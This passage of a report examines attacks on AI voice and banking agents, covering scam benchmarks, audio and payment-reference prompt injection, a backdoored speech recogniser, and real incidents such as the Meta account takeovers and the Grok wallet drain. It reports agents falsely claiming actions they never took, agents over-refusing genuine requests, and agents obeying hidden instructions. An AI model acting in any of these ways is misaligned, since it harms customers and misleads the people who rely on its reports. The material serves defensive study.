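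The character the attacker played made little difference, a few percentage points on average. Letting the attacker switch characters during a call also changed little, as did using Grok 4.1 instead of GPT-4o as the attacker. Three human volunteers got past the identity check more often than the synthetic callers on every model, by 3 to 5 percentage points, but their results on the other goals were mixed. Li and colleagues think that people improvise better when an agent asks them to prove who they are. But the same three people attacked all seven models, so the pattern may partly reflect their particular talents.

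### Newer voice agents

Voice agents tested in the summer of 2026 usually turned down callers who simply claimed authority. In *VAmoS Bench*, Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026) had simulated callers phone 11 voice agents that worked as the card-support line of a fictional bank. The agents could freeze, cancel, activate and replace cards, but they had to match the card's last four digits, the caller's name, and an address or phone number before revealing or changing anything. About a third of the 100 scenarios pressured the agent, and each agent went through every scenario three times. A model graded each call from both the conversation and the record of tool calls, so an agent couldn't pass by saying the right thing if it took the wrong action.

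| What the caller tried | Calls the agents handled correctly, out of 33 |
|---|---|
| Claiming to be a branch manager | 33 |
| Applying pressure as a bank employee | 32 |
| Claiming to have passed the identity check already | 29 |
| Asking which detail was wrong | 13 |
| Fishing for the name or address on file | 11 |
| Failing the identity check repeatedly | 11 |
| Impatiently trying to skip the offer of a freeze | 13 |
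| Demanding a replacement card without a freeze | 1 |

The middle rows are more worrying than they look, because an agent that refuses to act but reveals which detail was wrong still helps the caller with his next attempt. Suppose a thief has ten possible names and ten possible addresses for a card. If the agent tells him only that the details don't match, he may need 100 guesses to find the right pair. If it tells him which of the two is wrong, he needs at most 20, and he can spread them over several calls.

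In the last two rows, the bank's procedure required the agent to offer to freeze a lost or stolen card before ordering a new one, so that nobody could use the old card in the meantime. The callers only objected to this step, without lying about who they were or claiming any special authority, and the agents dropped it in most of these calls.

In *VAmoS Part Deux*, Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026) ran a second test, this time with 14 voice agents on an energy company's billing line, including newer systems such as GPT-Live and Gemini 3.8 Live. They moved the identity check from the model to its tools, which refused all access to the account until the caller's details matched. After a failed attempt, the checking tool reported how many tries were left but never which detail was wrong, so the model could not leak that information, although it could still have made up a hint. The tool locked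 after three failures.

The agents respected this restriction on 99% of calls, but the callers were customers with ordinary requests, so the figure doesn't measure resistance to fraudsters. The agents made the right account changes on only 54.8% of calls. Of the calls that the simulated customer considered successful, 54.2% had failed, often because the agent gave an assurance that its tool calls didn't support. A customer who is wrongly told that a payment has gone through or a card is frozen has no reason to call back.

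Veris AI, which employs Meyer and colleagues, runs the simulation platform used for both tests, so it has an interest in showing that voice agents need testing. But it doesn't sell the agents, and the weaknesses it found appeared across many suppliers.

### Long conversations with a personal agent

Someone writing to a personal agent can spend much longer building up a story than a bank phone call allows, since such calls last a few minutes. The agent may also hold its owner's passwords as well as his money. He, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SEA*, using text rather than speech. They gave each agent control of more than 30 simulated apps belonging to an invented owner. With advice from anti-fraud specialists, they wrote 320 tasks based on documented frauds, half in Chinese and half in English. GPT-5.4 played the scammer and could reach the agent only by sending it messages.

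In one task the scammer poses as the owner's mother and says his father is in hospital. She asks for a little money for parking and food, then, over the following messages, for medicine, hospital fees and a relative's flight. An attack counted as a success if the agent paid or gave away sensitive information. The table shows the success rates, first for persuasion alone and then with injected instructions added to the scammer's messages.

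| Model | Chinese, persuasion only | Chinese, with injection | English, persuasion only | English, with injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 16.9% | 42.5% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 68.8% | 43.1% | 72.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.0% | 15.6% | 40.6% | 23.8% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 36.2% | 66.2% | 50.0% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 52.5% | 48.8% | 38.8% | 27.5% |
| MiniMax 2.7 | 58.1% | 70.6% | 39.4% | 46.2% |
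| GLM-5 | 61.8% | 56.2% | 53.7% | 23.8% |
| DeepSeek-v4 | 75.0% | 82.5% | 72.5% | 83.8% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 75.6% | 76.9% | 75.0% | 78.8% |
| Seed 2.0 | 79.4% | 85.6% | 94.4% | 88.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.3% | 86.2% | 90.0% | 94.4% |
| GPT-5.4 with safety rules | 0.6% | 45.0% | 16.3% | 70.6% |
| GLM-5 with safety rules | 36.9% | 50.0% | 35.0% | 21.3% |
| Qwen3-8B after special training | 38.8% | 51.3% | 41.3% | 53.1% |

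GPT-5.4 was more than twice as easy to deceive in English as in Chinese, while Gemini 3.1 was harder to deceive in English. The researchers wrote the English and Chinese tasks separately, so differences between their stories may explain these gaps as much as the language does.

The agents had a contact list and a search engine, which would have exposed the scam on the easier tasks. For example, a call to the real mother would have shown that she was well and at home. But the models rarely used these tools. On the Chinese tasks, each of the 11 models checked less than 32% of the claims it could have checked, and GPT-6 checked only 13.8%. GPT-6's low loss rate therefore came more from general caution than from checking claims.

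Many agents also falsely claimed to have taken actions, such as calling the police. GPT-6 made 54 such claims over the 160 Chinese tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 made 195. These claims did no immediate harm, but an owner who believes his agent has already raised the alarm may not raise it himself.

Small first payments helped the scammer because the agents judged each request separately and didn't add up the total. In one conversation, GLM-5 sent 10,250 yuan in six payments that rose from 50 yuan to 5,000. It flagged a link asking for payment details as suspicious and refused to use it, but in the same message it offered to keep sending money directly. A person who received such a link would start to wonder whether the sender was really his mother.

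Scams succeeded much more often when the agent couldn't reach anybody to check the story. In the hardest tasks, the people it could reach were the scammer's accomplices. In one of these tasks, DeepSeek-v4 contacted all five available people, heard the same story from each, and paid out $6,550. Accomplices also confirmed the fraudster's story at Fideuram.

### Safety rules and training

He and colleagues then added five rules to the instructions of two models. The rules included confirming any transfer request through an independent channel, never entering passwords on outside pages, and not letting urgency override verification. With these rules, GPT-5.4 lost one of the 160 Chinese tasks, or 0.6%. When the scammer's messages also contained injected instructions, the model lost 72, or 45%.

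Persuasion and injection probably work against a rule in different ways. A scammer's story about a hospital leaves the rule "verify first" in place, and GPT-5.4 nearly always followed it. Injected text includes an instruction to disregard the rule, and the model may treat that instruction as overriding the earlier rule. On the English tasks, the rules made almost no difference once the scammer added injection. The scammer succeeded 70.6% of the time with the rules and 72.5% without them.

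With Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, injection more than halved the scammer's success on the Chinese tasks, apparently because the crude commands gave him away. Resisting a sad story and resisting a false command therefore seem to be separate abilities, and a model's result on one is a poor guide to the other. For most models on the Chinese tasks, injection also lowered the average loss, since the blunt demand cut short the slow build-up to larger sums, but for GPT-5.4 the average rose from 53 to 496 yuan per task.

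The 0.6% result also had a drawback. The researchers sent the agents genuine requests from real contacts, who confirmed them when asked. On the Chinese set, GPT-5.4 refused 45% of these even without the added rules, and 55% with them. It completed just over a quarter. A bank could not accept that, and customers would soon switch the agent off or look for ways around it.

Training offered a better compromise. The researchers took Qwen3-8B, the small model that had lost 84.3% of the Chinese tasks, and trained it against GPT-5.4, which generated new scams and refined the ones that failed. The small model was rewarded for checking claims and resisting pressure, and penalised for making risky transfers or revealing passwords. Training also included genuine requests, so the model could not score well by refusing everything. Its loss rate fell to 38.8%. It still completed 87.5% of genuine Chinese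 requests, most of them after checking, and refused only 5%.

That is a large improvement for a small model, but the model still lost almost two in five conversations, and about half when the scammer added injection. GPT-5.4 played the scammer in both the training and the final test, so a different scammer might do better, even though the researchers kept the test tasks out of the training. In a smaller set of tests, the loss rate was lowest after five rounds of training, at 40%, and had risen to 45% by the seventh.

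### Forged evidence and newer models

The same laboratory later tested newer models against scammers who could back up their stories with forged images, documents, websites, apps and videos. *Multimodal-SEA* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran 608 tasks on seven models, with DeepSeek-v4-Pro as the scammer. The scammer succeeded in 7.1% of tasks against Claude Opus 5 and 34.5% against GPT-5.6-Sol, the highest rate among the seven. The tasks and the scammer differ from those in the earlier test, so these rates don't show whether models have improved overall.

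Checking more claims is not enough to protect an agent from deception. The newer models checked between 46% and 82% of the claims they could have checked, far more than their predecessors. In a comparison on 86 tasks, forged material made the agents check more, yet the scammer's success rate rose from 19.9% to 29.2%. For example, GPT-5.6-Sol paid for a family holiday after finding that a screenshot, a brochure, an app and a website agreed, but the scammer had made all four. An agent needs to check whether a source is independent of the person making the request, as well as whether the details match.

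Safety rules had the same mixed effect as before. They cut GPT-5.6-Sol's loss rate on the Chinese tasks from 34.8% to 10.8%, but the share of deceptive material it failed to recognise rose from 50.4% to 63.5%. Claude Opus 5, the hardest model to deceive, refused 32.1% of legitimate requests even after its own checks had confirmed them.

### From these tests to a bank's phone line

The message-based tests probably apply best to personal agents like Muse and Dots, which can keep a conversation going for days. A bank's telephone agent has less time and fewer powers, and it doesn't hold the customer's passwords. Callers trying to deceive it are also more likely to pose as the customer or bank staff than as somebody's mother.

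Speech could make an agent easier or harder to persuade. A frightened or tearful voice may affect a model that processes audio directly, but nobody has measured this properly. The small effect of character in *Aegis* suggests that tone matters less to a model than to a person, but the study's synthetic voices may not have sounded very distressed.

Speed is a clearer problem, because callers expect a reply within a second or two and companies therefore tend to choose small, fast models for the phone. Six of the 14 agents in the billing test ran on GPT-4.1 mini. GPT-6's results in a text test may therefore overstate how well the agent that answers the phone would do.

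However, the simulations leave out most of what a bank does after a tool call. *SEA* has no delayed payments or second identity check, and a simulated transfer always goes through. A real bank's fraud checks would stop some of the payments counted as losses, but none of these studies attacked a working bank, so it is unknown how many.

A real attacker can also call more than once. If each call has a 3.2% chance of success, the lowest rate for privilege escalation in *Aegis*, at least one of 50 independent calls would succeed about 80% of the time. Even at 0.6% per call, the chance is about one in four. A bank can reduce these odds by locking an account after a few failures, but only if it notices that the calls are related. Placing the calls no longer takes much work. *For Prompt Injection, Press 1*, Zhang's poster at the hacker conference DEF CON, describes an open-source tool that calls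 real voice agents, speaks prepared attack scenarios and searches the transcripts for signs of success.

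## Instructions hidden in speech, sound and records

Some attackers give an agent orders instead of trying to persuade it. Prompt injection is text or sound that a model treats as an instruction even though it comes from someone with no right to instruct the model. The injection is indirect when a third party puts it in material that the agent reads or hears while serving its user.

### One stream for rules, requests and records

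The model receives one long sequence containing the bank's rules, the customer's words and whatever the agent's tools return, such as a list of recent transactions. Developers put markers between the parts and train the model to rank the bank's rules above the customer's words, and both above the contents of a document. But the model only learns this ranking from examples, and nothing enforces it, so unusual or cleverly written text can override it.

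An ordinary payment program has separate fields for the amount, the payee and the reference. Anyone can write anything in the reference field, and a properly built program will store and print the text but never carry it out as an instruction. A language model has no equivalent of that field. It processes the reference and the bank's rules in the same way, and it couldn't summarise or explain the reference otherwise.

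Speech makes data and instructions even harder to tell apart. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* that sound can be both at once. Suppose a customer plays a voicemail to her agent and asks what the caller wanted. Her question is an instruction and the voicemail is only data to analyse, but both reach the model as speech through the same microphone.

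### Where persuasion ends

Suppose a thief sends a customer an invoice that looks like her supplier's but gives a new account number. She tells her agent to pay it, and the agent adds the new payee and sends the money. This is closer to persuasion than to injection, because the agent did what she asked but relied on a false statement, as many accounts clerks have done. Now suppose the invoice also has a line telling any software that reads it to skip the bank's confirmation step. A clerk would find that odd and ignore it. If the model follows it, the thief has injected an instruction.

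The boundary between facts and instructions is unclear because the customer wants the agent to take the amount and account number from the invoice. An agent that ignored the whole invoice would be useless, but one that accepted its facts and ignored its instructions would still pay a thief who had supplied a false account number. Stopping this requires a check with the real supplier, and the system must also prevent any invoice from changing the payment procedure.

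A caller can also inject instructions by saying something that imitates a message from the bank's software. The scammers in *SEA* did this in writing and got past safety rules that had almost stopped attempts at persuasion. On a phone call, the caller gains only the powers that the agent has on that call. An indirect attack can do more damage because the agent may be working for a customer who has already logged in.

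### Early attacks on smart speakers

Broadcasts were triggering voice assistants before the assistants ran on large language models. In January 2017 a television presenter in San Diego repeated a child's order for a doll's house, and viewers complained that their Amazon Echo speakers had tried to order one too. A few months later Burger King ran an advertisement that deliberately made Google's speakers read out a description of its hamburger.

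Researchers also looked for commands that people would not notice. In 2017, DolphinAttack sent spoken commands as ultrasound, which people can't hear but which imperfections in microphones turn back into speech. In 2018, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner altered recordings very slightly so that a speech recogniser transcribed them as a sentence of their choice. The consequences were small because smart speakers at the time understood only a limited set of commands. A language-model agent accepts almost any wording and can work out several steps by itself.

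### Another voice in the room

*Piggybacking on Perception* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who plays a hidden command while the user is speaking to her agent. He knows nothing about the model's internals and can't control what she says, but the attack only requires getting a sound to her microphone.

The team disguised the commands in ten ways. Some used ultrasound, as DolphinAttack had. Others made the speech sound like background noise, or left it audible but hard for the user to follow, for example by using a language she doesn't know. A user concentrating on her own request ignores these sounds, but a model trained on many languages and poor recordings may still recognize the words.

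Liu and colleagues produced 2,160 of these recordings, set in eight situations ranging from controlling a smart home to managing money, and tested 11 agents. Attacks on Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 69.1% of the time on average. An attack counted as successful if the model followed the attacker's command in a simulated environment, and the researchers warn that a real product would not necessarily carry out the same action. They also tried selected attacks on a Doubao AI smartphone, a Chinese phone whose assistant can operate other apps, and these worked too. The volunteers found some of the commands hard to notice or understand.

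This attacker needs a loudspeaker near the user while she talks to her agent, which limits how many people he can reach. A popular video playing in the background could remove that limit, as the 2017 television broadcasts did by accident.

Liu and colleagues doubt that the answer is speaker verification, which would make an agent obey only its owner's voice. Verification is less reliable in noise and slows the conversation, and many agents serve people who have never stored a voice sample. Their own defence needs no stored sample. It separates the overlapping sounds and checks whether the instructions come from a single speaker. Its accuracy reached 96%, but false alarms increased where many people were talking. For a bank, those false alarms would include calls from customers on crowded trains and calls in which a customer's carer or interpreter speaks.

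### Commands inside a recording

An attacker who can't be near the user can prepare a recording and wait for an agent to process it. Chen and colleagues list several ways this could happen. People ask assistants to summarise recorded conversations and online videos. An AI note-taker in an online meeting processes audio from any participant. Some personal agents also fetch audio from web pages and messages without their owner choosing each file.

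Chen and colleagues' attack, AudioHijack, changes a recording in a way that sounds to people like the natural echo of a room. The changes push the model towards a particular reply containing the attacker's instruction, which the model then follows as though the user had given it. Because nobody speaks the command in the recording, a person who listened to the file, or a separate program that transcribed it, would probably find nothing wrong.

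The attacker must be able to alter the audio file and must know the model's design and its parameters, the numbers it learned in training. He doesn't need to know what the user will ask. He can realistically know the design and parameters of models that anyone can download, but not of those whose developers keep the parameters secret.

The researchers tested 13 fairly small, downloadable models. They prepared each recording using 100 sample requests and tested it with 100 others. Average success ranged from 79% to 96%, depending on what they wanted the model to do. One older model, SpeechGPT, was much harder to control.

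Three of the models could use tools to search the web, download a file, read a calendar and send an email. On average, attacks succeeded most often at making them run an unwanted search (96%) and least often at making them read the user's calendar and email it to a stranger (79%). Voxtral Mini, from the French company Mistral, completed the calendar task in only 59% of trials because it often asked the user for confirmation before sending the email, which it could do without recognising the attack.

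Chen and colleagues then sent recordings to three commercial agents, one from Microsoft and two from Mistral. The table shows how often each kind of misbehaviour occurred.

| What the recording made the agent do | Phi-4 Multimodal (Microsoft) | Voxtral Mini (Mistral) | Voxtral Small (Mistral) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim that it could not hear the audio | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refuse the user's request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
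| State false information | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Give the user a phishing link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Take on a different persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Use a tool without permission | 58% | 65% | 41% |

The rates are for recordings that had already worked on the researchers' own copies of the models, so a new recording would succeed less often. The first two agents are commercial versions of models that the team could download. The team tested Voxtral Small with recordings made for Voxtral Mini, which processes sound with the same component but has a different language model, and most of the rates fell. Chen and colleagues say the attack does not yet transfer well between families of models. They did not show that it works on the closed models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

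They also delivered every recording as a file and did not test phones or smart speakers. None of the tools could make a payment. The results apply most directly to a personal agent that receives voice messages or sits in on meetings. A bank's telephone line compresses the sound, which might destroy the changes, but nobody has measured that for this attack.

The effect is weaker in longer recordings. In a test on the smallest model, the aim was simply to make it claim that it could not hear. Altering 15 seconds of audio worked 97% of the time in a one-minute clip and 58% of the time in a ten-minute clip. Altering 30 seconds of the ten-minute clip raised the rate to 89%.

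### A recogniser that adds a sentence

An attacker who can tamper with the speech recogniser needs no special sound. Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026), in *You Are the Trigger*, gave a recogniser a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. Their trigger was one person's ordinary voice. When she spoke, the recogniser transcribed her words and added a request for a $5,000 bank transfer. It transcribed other people's speech almost as before.

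For the main experiment, the researchers at Imperial College London retrained Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI lets anyone download, on two minutes of the actress Judi Dench's real speech and 18 minutes of cloned speech. They then ran 190 other recordings of her through the retrained recogniser and passed the transcripts to agents in a simulated bank.

The recogniser added the transfer request to its transcripts of 93.2% of her recordings and 1.7% of other people's. When given a transcript with the extra request, the agents made the transfer 47.9% of the time with Claude Haiku, 57.3% with GPT-4o, 70.8% with Claude Sonnet and 82.3% with Claude Opus. The GPT-4o figure varied widely between runs. Multiplying the rates for the two stages suggests that roughly 45% to 77% of her recordings would have led to a transfer, depending on the model. The paper's abstract gives slightly different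 rates, but they would lead to the same conclusion.

Unlike the other attacks, this one gives the agent little chance of noticing it. The transfer request arrives as part of the customer's own message, so an agent that distrusted everything in documents and background noise would still follow it. Speaker verification wouldn't help, because the customer really is speaking. The transcript would contain a request she never made, and a bank that kept only transcripts could not prove that she hadn't made it, so it needs to keep the audio as well. It could also run a second recogniser from another supplier on any request to move money and compare the two transcripts.

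Krčo and colleagues also trained a recogniser to add or remove the word "not" when the chosen person spoke. This worked in 35% of the sentences where it was possible, but the training made the recogniser noticeably worse at transcribing everyone's speech. Still, a reversed instruction would be harder to spot afterwards than an extra sentence about a transfer.

The attacker has to reach the recogniser before the bank installs it, perhaps as a dishonest employee or by hacking a supplier. That is much harder than making a phone call, but a single success could affect every call the chosen customer makes. The attack is also less reliable than the main result suggests. A simpler version, which replaced the transcript with a fixed phrase, worked on 90.2% of Dench's recordings but on only 50% to 68% for four other actors. Limiting the sound to telephone frequencies cut the success rate for Dench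 to 53.2%, again with large differences between runs.

Retraining the altered Whisper on clean recordings removed the backdoor almost completely, even without recordings of the person it targeted. Retraining was less reliable on Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that takes in sound directly. In one set of tests, it reduced the attack's average success rate only from 46.5% to 32.5%. A bank that adapts a recogniser to its own customers' calls may therefore remove such a backdoor without knowing it was there, but it can't rely on this.

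### Text in a payment reference

Attackers can hide instructions more easily in written records, because an agent reads many of them and strangers can add to some of them. For example, anyone who knows a customer's account number can send her a small payment with instructions in the reference field and wait for her agent to read them.

Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe a test of hidden instructions on the assistant of Bunq, a Dutch digital bank with more than 20 million customers. They sent two cents to an account with an instruction to the assistant in the payment description. When the account holder later asked the assistant about her recent transactions, it retrieved the description with the rest of the data and followed the instruction. It then showed her a phishing message that looked like a request from the bank to confirm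 her identity again.

The test moved only the two cents, and the customer would still have had to fall for the message. But the message came from the bank's own assistant, inside its app, and could mention her real transactions, so even customers who have learned to distrust unexpected emails would have little reason to distrust it.

The attack used the agent's ability to read past transactions, one of the least dangerous abilities an agent can have. A voice agent with the same weakness might read the false message aloud. The customer could not click on a link, but the agent might give her a criminal's phone number to call, and she would have no screen on which to notice anything odd.

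Vissers and Van hamme work for Blue41, a company that sells software for monitoring AI agents, so the case is also an advertisement. Blue41 later published the same account, identifying the bank only as a leading European one. Blue41 says it and the bank checked together that the fixes worked. Bunq does not appear to have published its own version. A month before the first account, bunq's *Irish users trust bank-built AI nearly twice as much as generic chatbots* (2026) promoted the bank's assistant with a survey in which consumers ranked fraud prevention the most important use of AI in banking.

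In July, researchers at Positive Security found a more serious version of the problem by attacking the assistant of their own business bank, which they don't name (*Banking AI XSS*, 2026). The assistant could add new payees. The bank's website also displayed the assistant's replies without a basic safeguard, so the customer's browser would run any program code in a reply, with the same access as the logged-in customer.

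The researchers first delivered the code in a PDF invoice, as text in the same colour as the page. They then split it between the references of two one-cent payments. The payment network restricts the characters in a reference, which would normally keep such code out, but the assistant reconstructed it. In their demonstration the code retrieved only the user's email address, but they say a second proof of identity was the only remaining barrier to emptying the account.

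In the demonstration with payment references, the researchers repeated some of the instructions in the customer's own question, so the attack did not rely on the references alone. They did this to avoid sending too many suspicious payments through a live banking system. The PDF attack started when the customer asked the assistant to add the payee from the document, an ordinary request.

The bank said it had fixed the problem two days after the report, and the researchers confirmed that the website now seemed to treat the assistant's replies as plain text. That stops the code from running, but it doesn't stop the assistant from following instructions in an invoice or a payment reference, so a differently worded attack might still make it add the wrong payee.

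Attackers can also hide instructions in websites to deceive personal agents that shop for their owners. According to the OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), the security company Zscaler documented two active campaigns in which hidden text on web pages led agents to make unauthorised payments. Dang warns in *Prompt Injection*, on the German banking association's website, that such text can also make an assistant send users to a fake site or ask for their personal details.

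### How well filters work

Many companies put a filter in front of the model to catch injected instructions. Bunq's filter missed the text in the two-cent payment. According to Vissers and Van hamme, it caught a crude attempt with high confidence, but their final text looked like ordinary transaction data. That text became dangerous only when the assistant read it together with the customer's question. The bank that Positive Security tested also blocked the most familiar form of the code, but a less common form got through within the researchers' first two minutes with the chatbot.

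Text filters also have no text to check if the model takes in sound directly. Emvo, a voice AI company, built a classifier that analyzes the sound itself. In *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (Ranjan, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), the developers report that it missed seven of 300 malicious clips (2.33%) and wrongly flagged one of 647 safe ones (0.15%). It takes about a tenth of a second on a mid-range graphics processor, which is fast enough for a phone call.

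With so few clips, the true miss rate could be from about 1% to 5%, and the true false-alarm rate could be close to 1%. Actors recorded the clips in English in a studio. The developers have not measured the effect of telephone compression or background noise, although noise was present in four of the seven clips the classifier missed. The classifier also averages the sound over a whole clip, so sustained features count for more than brief ones. It might therefore miss a short command in a long stretch of harmless speech.

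In *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, Feng, Li Liang and colleagues (2026) independently tested the same classifier as a guard for ten downloadable models. They used jailbreaks, in which the user himself tries to get a harmful answer, so their results are only a rough guide to injection. The classifier reduced the average attack success rate from 24.5% to 16.5%. It stopped nearly all attacks that stated the harmful request openly. When an attacker repeated a request in different voices, accents and speaking styles until one version worked, the classifier reduced the success rate only from 45.8% to 44.1%.

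Chen and colleagues tried several other defences against AudioHijack. Warning the model about injected commands, with examples, lowered most attack success rates by less than seven percentage points. Asking the model afterwards whether its reply matched the user's request caught few attacks. Hiding parts of the sound from the model to see whether its predictions changed sharply worked better but raised many false alarms.

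The researchers' best detector used the model's attention weights, which determine how much each part of the input influences the reply. AudioHijack draws attention away from the user's request and towards the recording, which leaves a recognisable pattern. But when the researchers changed the attack to weaken that pattern, the detector caught far fewer recordings, while the attack's success rate fell by at most ten percentage points. A bank that rents a model over the internet also usually can't see the attention weights this detector needs.

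The table brings the error rates together. They come from different attacks and can't be ranked against one another.

| Defence | Attacks stopped | Effect on harmless use |
|---|---|---|
| Model reviews its own reply (Chen and colleagues) | 28% | 4% wrongly flagged |
| Hiding parts of the sound (Chen and colleagues) | 64% to 79% | 21% to 36% wrongly flagged |
| Watching attention (Chen and colleagues) | 93%, or 69% after the attacker adapted | 2% of flags wrong, or 10% after he adapted |
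| Speech classifier, developers' test (Ranjan and colleagues) | 97.7% | 0.15% wrongly flagged |
| Speech classifier, independent test (Feng and colleagues) | About a third | Refusals rose from 17.1% to 30.7% |
| Warning in the model's instructions (Feng and colleagues) | About three quarters | Refusals rose from 17.1% to 46.1% |

The warning in the last row worked far better than the one Chen and colleagues tried, probably because a jailbreak leaves the model able to attend to the warning, while AudioHijack draws its attention elsewhere. But the warning in the last row also made the models refuse almost half of the harmless requests. Those requests were designed to resemble harmful ones, so a bank's customers would probably meet fewer refusals, but turning away even one honest caller in ten would be expensive.

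A bank should trust the developers' 97.7% least of all the figures in the table, although it is the most attractive. The test clips came from the same recording project as the training clips, and no attacker was trying to get past the classifier. Anyone can download the classifier, so a criminal could test recordings at home and use only those that pass. A private filter would make this harder, but he could still send several small payments with different references and see whether any worked.

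Filters are still worth having, because they stop people who copy a well-known trick and they cost little to run. When a filter flags something, the bank could withdraw only the tools that involve money or account details and let the agent keep answering questions, as with suspected voice clones. The bank needs other protection against injections that no filter catches, such as a design in which text from outside can never choose the payee.

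## Documented incidents

Nobody has publicly confirmed a theft through a bank's voice agent, but attackers have deceived agents on other services, including some with powers that a bank might give its own. Nearly all of the known incidents involved text rather than speech.

### The Instagram takeovers

In March 2026 Meta announced AI support for every Facebook and Instagram account, including help with password resets, according to The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot*. Meta promoted the assistant partly as a defence against account theft. Users needed this help because recovering a locked account could take weeks of exchanges with an automated ticketing system, according to a security blog quoted by Krebs on Security (2026).

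Attackers soon used the assistant to steal accounts. An attacker would start a password reset on somebody else's account, using an internet connection that appeared to be near the owner's home, then open a chat with the assistant and ask it to attach his own email address to the account. The assistant sent a code to that address. After typing the code into the chat, he could choose a new password without access to the owner's email. TechCrunch confirmed that the mailbox shown in one attacker's video had received the code, according to The Next Web's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by asking Meta’s own AI chatbot*.

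The figure of 20,225 victims, 30 of whom lived in Maine, comes from a notice that Meta filed with the state's attorney general (Office of the Maine Attorney General, *Data Breach Notices*, 2026). The notice dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, more than six weeks later. The method may predate the breach, since The CyberSec Guru, another security blog, traced its first mention on Telegram to late March.

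Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, reports 37 users in that state. Meta counted people whose password the tool had reset, who had no two-factor authentication, and whose account an unauthorised person had probably entered. It calls the number an upper bound because some of these people may have been recovering their own accounts. SecurityWeek applies the same caveat to the total of 20,225, but This Week in Security wrongly gave that total as a minimum, writing "at least" 20,225.

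Reports also differ on when Meta reacted. According to The Decoder, the wave of prominent thefts began on Friday 29 May and Meta disabled the vulnerable functions that evening. Meta says it discovered the problem two days later, on 31 May, and switched the tool off the same day.

The attackers took over the Obama White House's old account and that of John Bentivegna, the most senior enlisted member of the US Space Force, and posted pro-Iranian images on both. They also stole short usernames, which collectors buy. Krebs on Security reports that the attackers estimated the names' resale value at more than half a million dollars, but this is not a confirmed loss. Meta doesn't know what personal information the attackers read. The accounts contained private messages, dates of birth and contact details, all of which could help a thief pass a bank's identity check.

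### What the assistant failed to check

Because the attacker had supplied the new email address himself, the code proved only that he could read mail sent there, not that he owned the account. No check compared the new address with the one already on file. Meta blames a bug in "a separate code path" and says the support tool itself worked as intended.

Meta's explanation of the attack fits the evidence better than The Decoder's, which calls it essentially a prompt injection. The attackers claimed an account that wasn't theirs and made a plain request, which the system carried out with hardly any persuasion. They didn't disguise an instruction as something else. A more cautious model would have helped only a little, because a short chat can't show who owns an account. Meta's claim that the tool worked is still generous, because the company had connected the assistant to a function that reset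 strangers' passwords.

The Next Web's claim that a human agent would have verified the caller first is doubtful, because callers easily got past the staff of five American mobile carriers in the SIM-swap study. A clerk whose software accepted any email address might have made the same mistake, but somebody would probably have noticed before it happened 20,000 times.

Meta had another identity check, in which it sometimes asked for a video of the user's face. The CyberSec Guru says attackers passed it with videos generated from the victim's public photographs. If so, a generated imitation of the user could fool this check, just as it can fool voice login.

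A confirmation sent to the old email address, or to a device the owner had already verified, would have caught most of these attempts. It would also have locked out some honest people, because many who ask for account recovery have lost access to their old email or phone. Companies are therefore tempted to let users bypass the check, and an attacker can do so simply by claiming to have lost his phone.

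### Two-factor authentication

Reports conflict on whether two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof such as a code sent to the owner's phone, stopped the attack. The Decoder wrote that the attackers bypassed it entirely. Meta says they could log in only where the owner had not turned it on. According to Krebs on Security, the attackers said the same, though they would have had every reason to boast about bypassing it. Two-factor authentication therefore probably kept them out of accounts that used it.

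The disagreement may come from treating the password reset and the login as one step. Meta's letter implies that an attacker could change the password on an account with two-factor authentication but could not then log in. Meta's figures don't show whether any attackers got past two-factor authentication, because Meta counted only accounts without it. If some did, their victims would be missing from the 20,225.

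Meta cancelled the outstanding reset links and made the affected users prove their identity again. It promised to repair the email check before bringing the tool back, a fix that matters more than any new wording in the assistant's instructions. It also promised to review account recovery on its other platforms.

### A payment ordered by another chatbot

In early May 2026, an attacker drained tokens from a cryptocurrency wallet without talking to the program that controlled it. The attacker used Grok, the chatbot that answers posts on the social network X, and Bankrbot, a trading bot that acts on messages there. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) puts the tokens' value at $150,000 to $200,000.

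An attacker posted a message in Morse code. Grok reportedly translated it into English in a public reply that tagged Bankrbot, which treated the reply as an order to pay. Somebody had earlier expanded what Grok's wallet could transfer, according to CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*. The attacker's post has since disappeared and CryptoSlate could not examine it, so its exact wording is uncertain. Most of the money reportedly came back, according to TodayOnChain's *How one trader used morse code to trick Grok*.

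Translating a message is harmless, and Grok may have done it correctly. The theft happened because Bankrbot treated Grok's output as the wallet holder's consent. A bank would make the same mistake if its payment software carried out any instruction the language model produced without checking that the customer had requested it. The change in the wallet's permissions also mattered, because a limit gives little protection if an attacker can raise it before requesting the money.

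The Bankrbot incident is the clearest public case of an agent losing money to injected instructions, though it involved no speech and no bank. Bankrbot could move cryptocurrency without the fraud checks and second proof of identity that a bank would normally require before its agent made a large payment, so the case is weak evidence of how often an attack on a bank would succeed.

### The web page that asked for $5,000

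Several articles about attacks on AI agents mention a web page written to make them pay $5,000. The example comes from *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Sewani's post for the security company Forcepoint. His team searched live websites for phrases common in prompt injections and published ten examples. The $5,000 example was a comment in the page's code, which browsers don't display. It gave a PayPal link, the amount and the steps for completing the payment.

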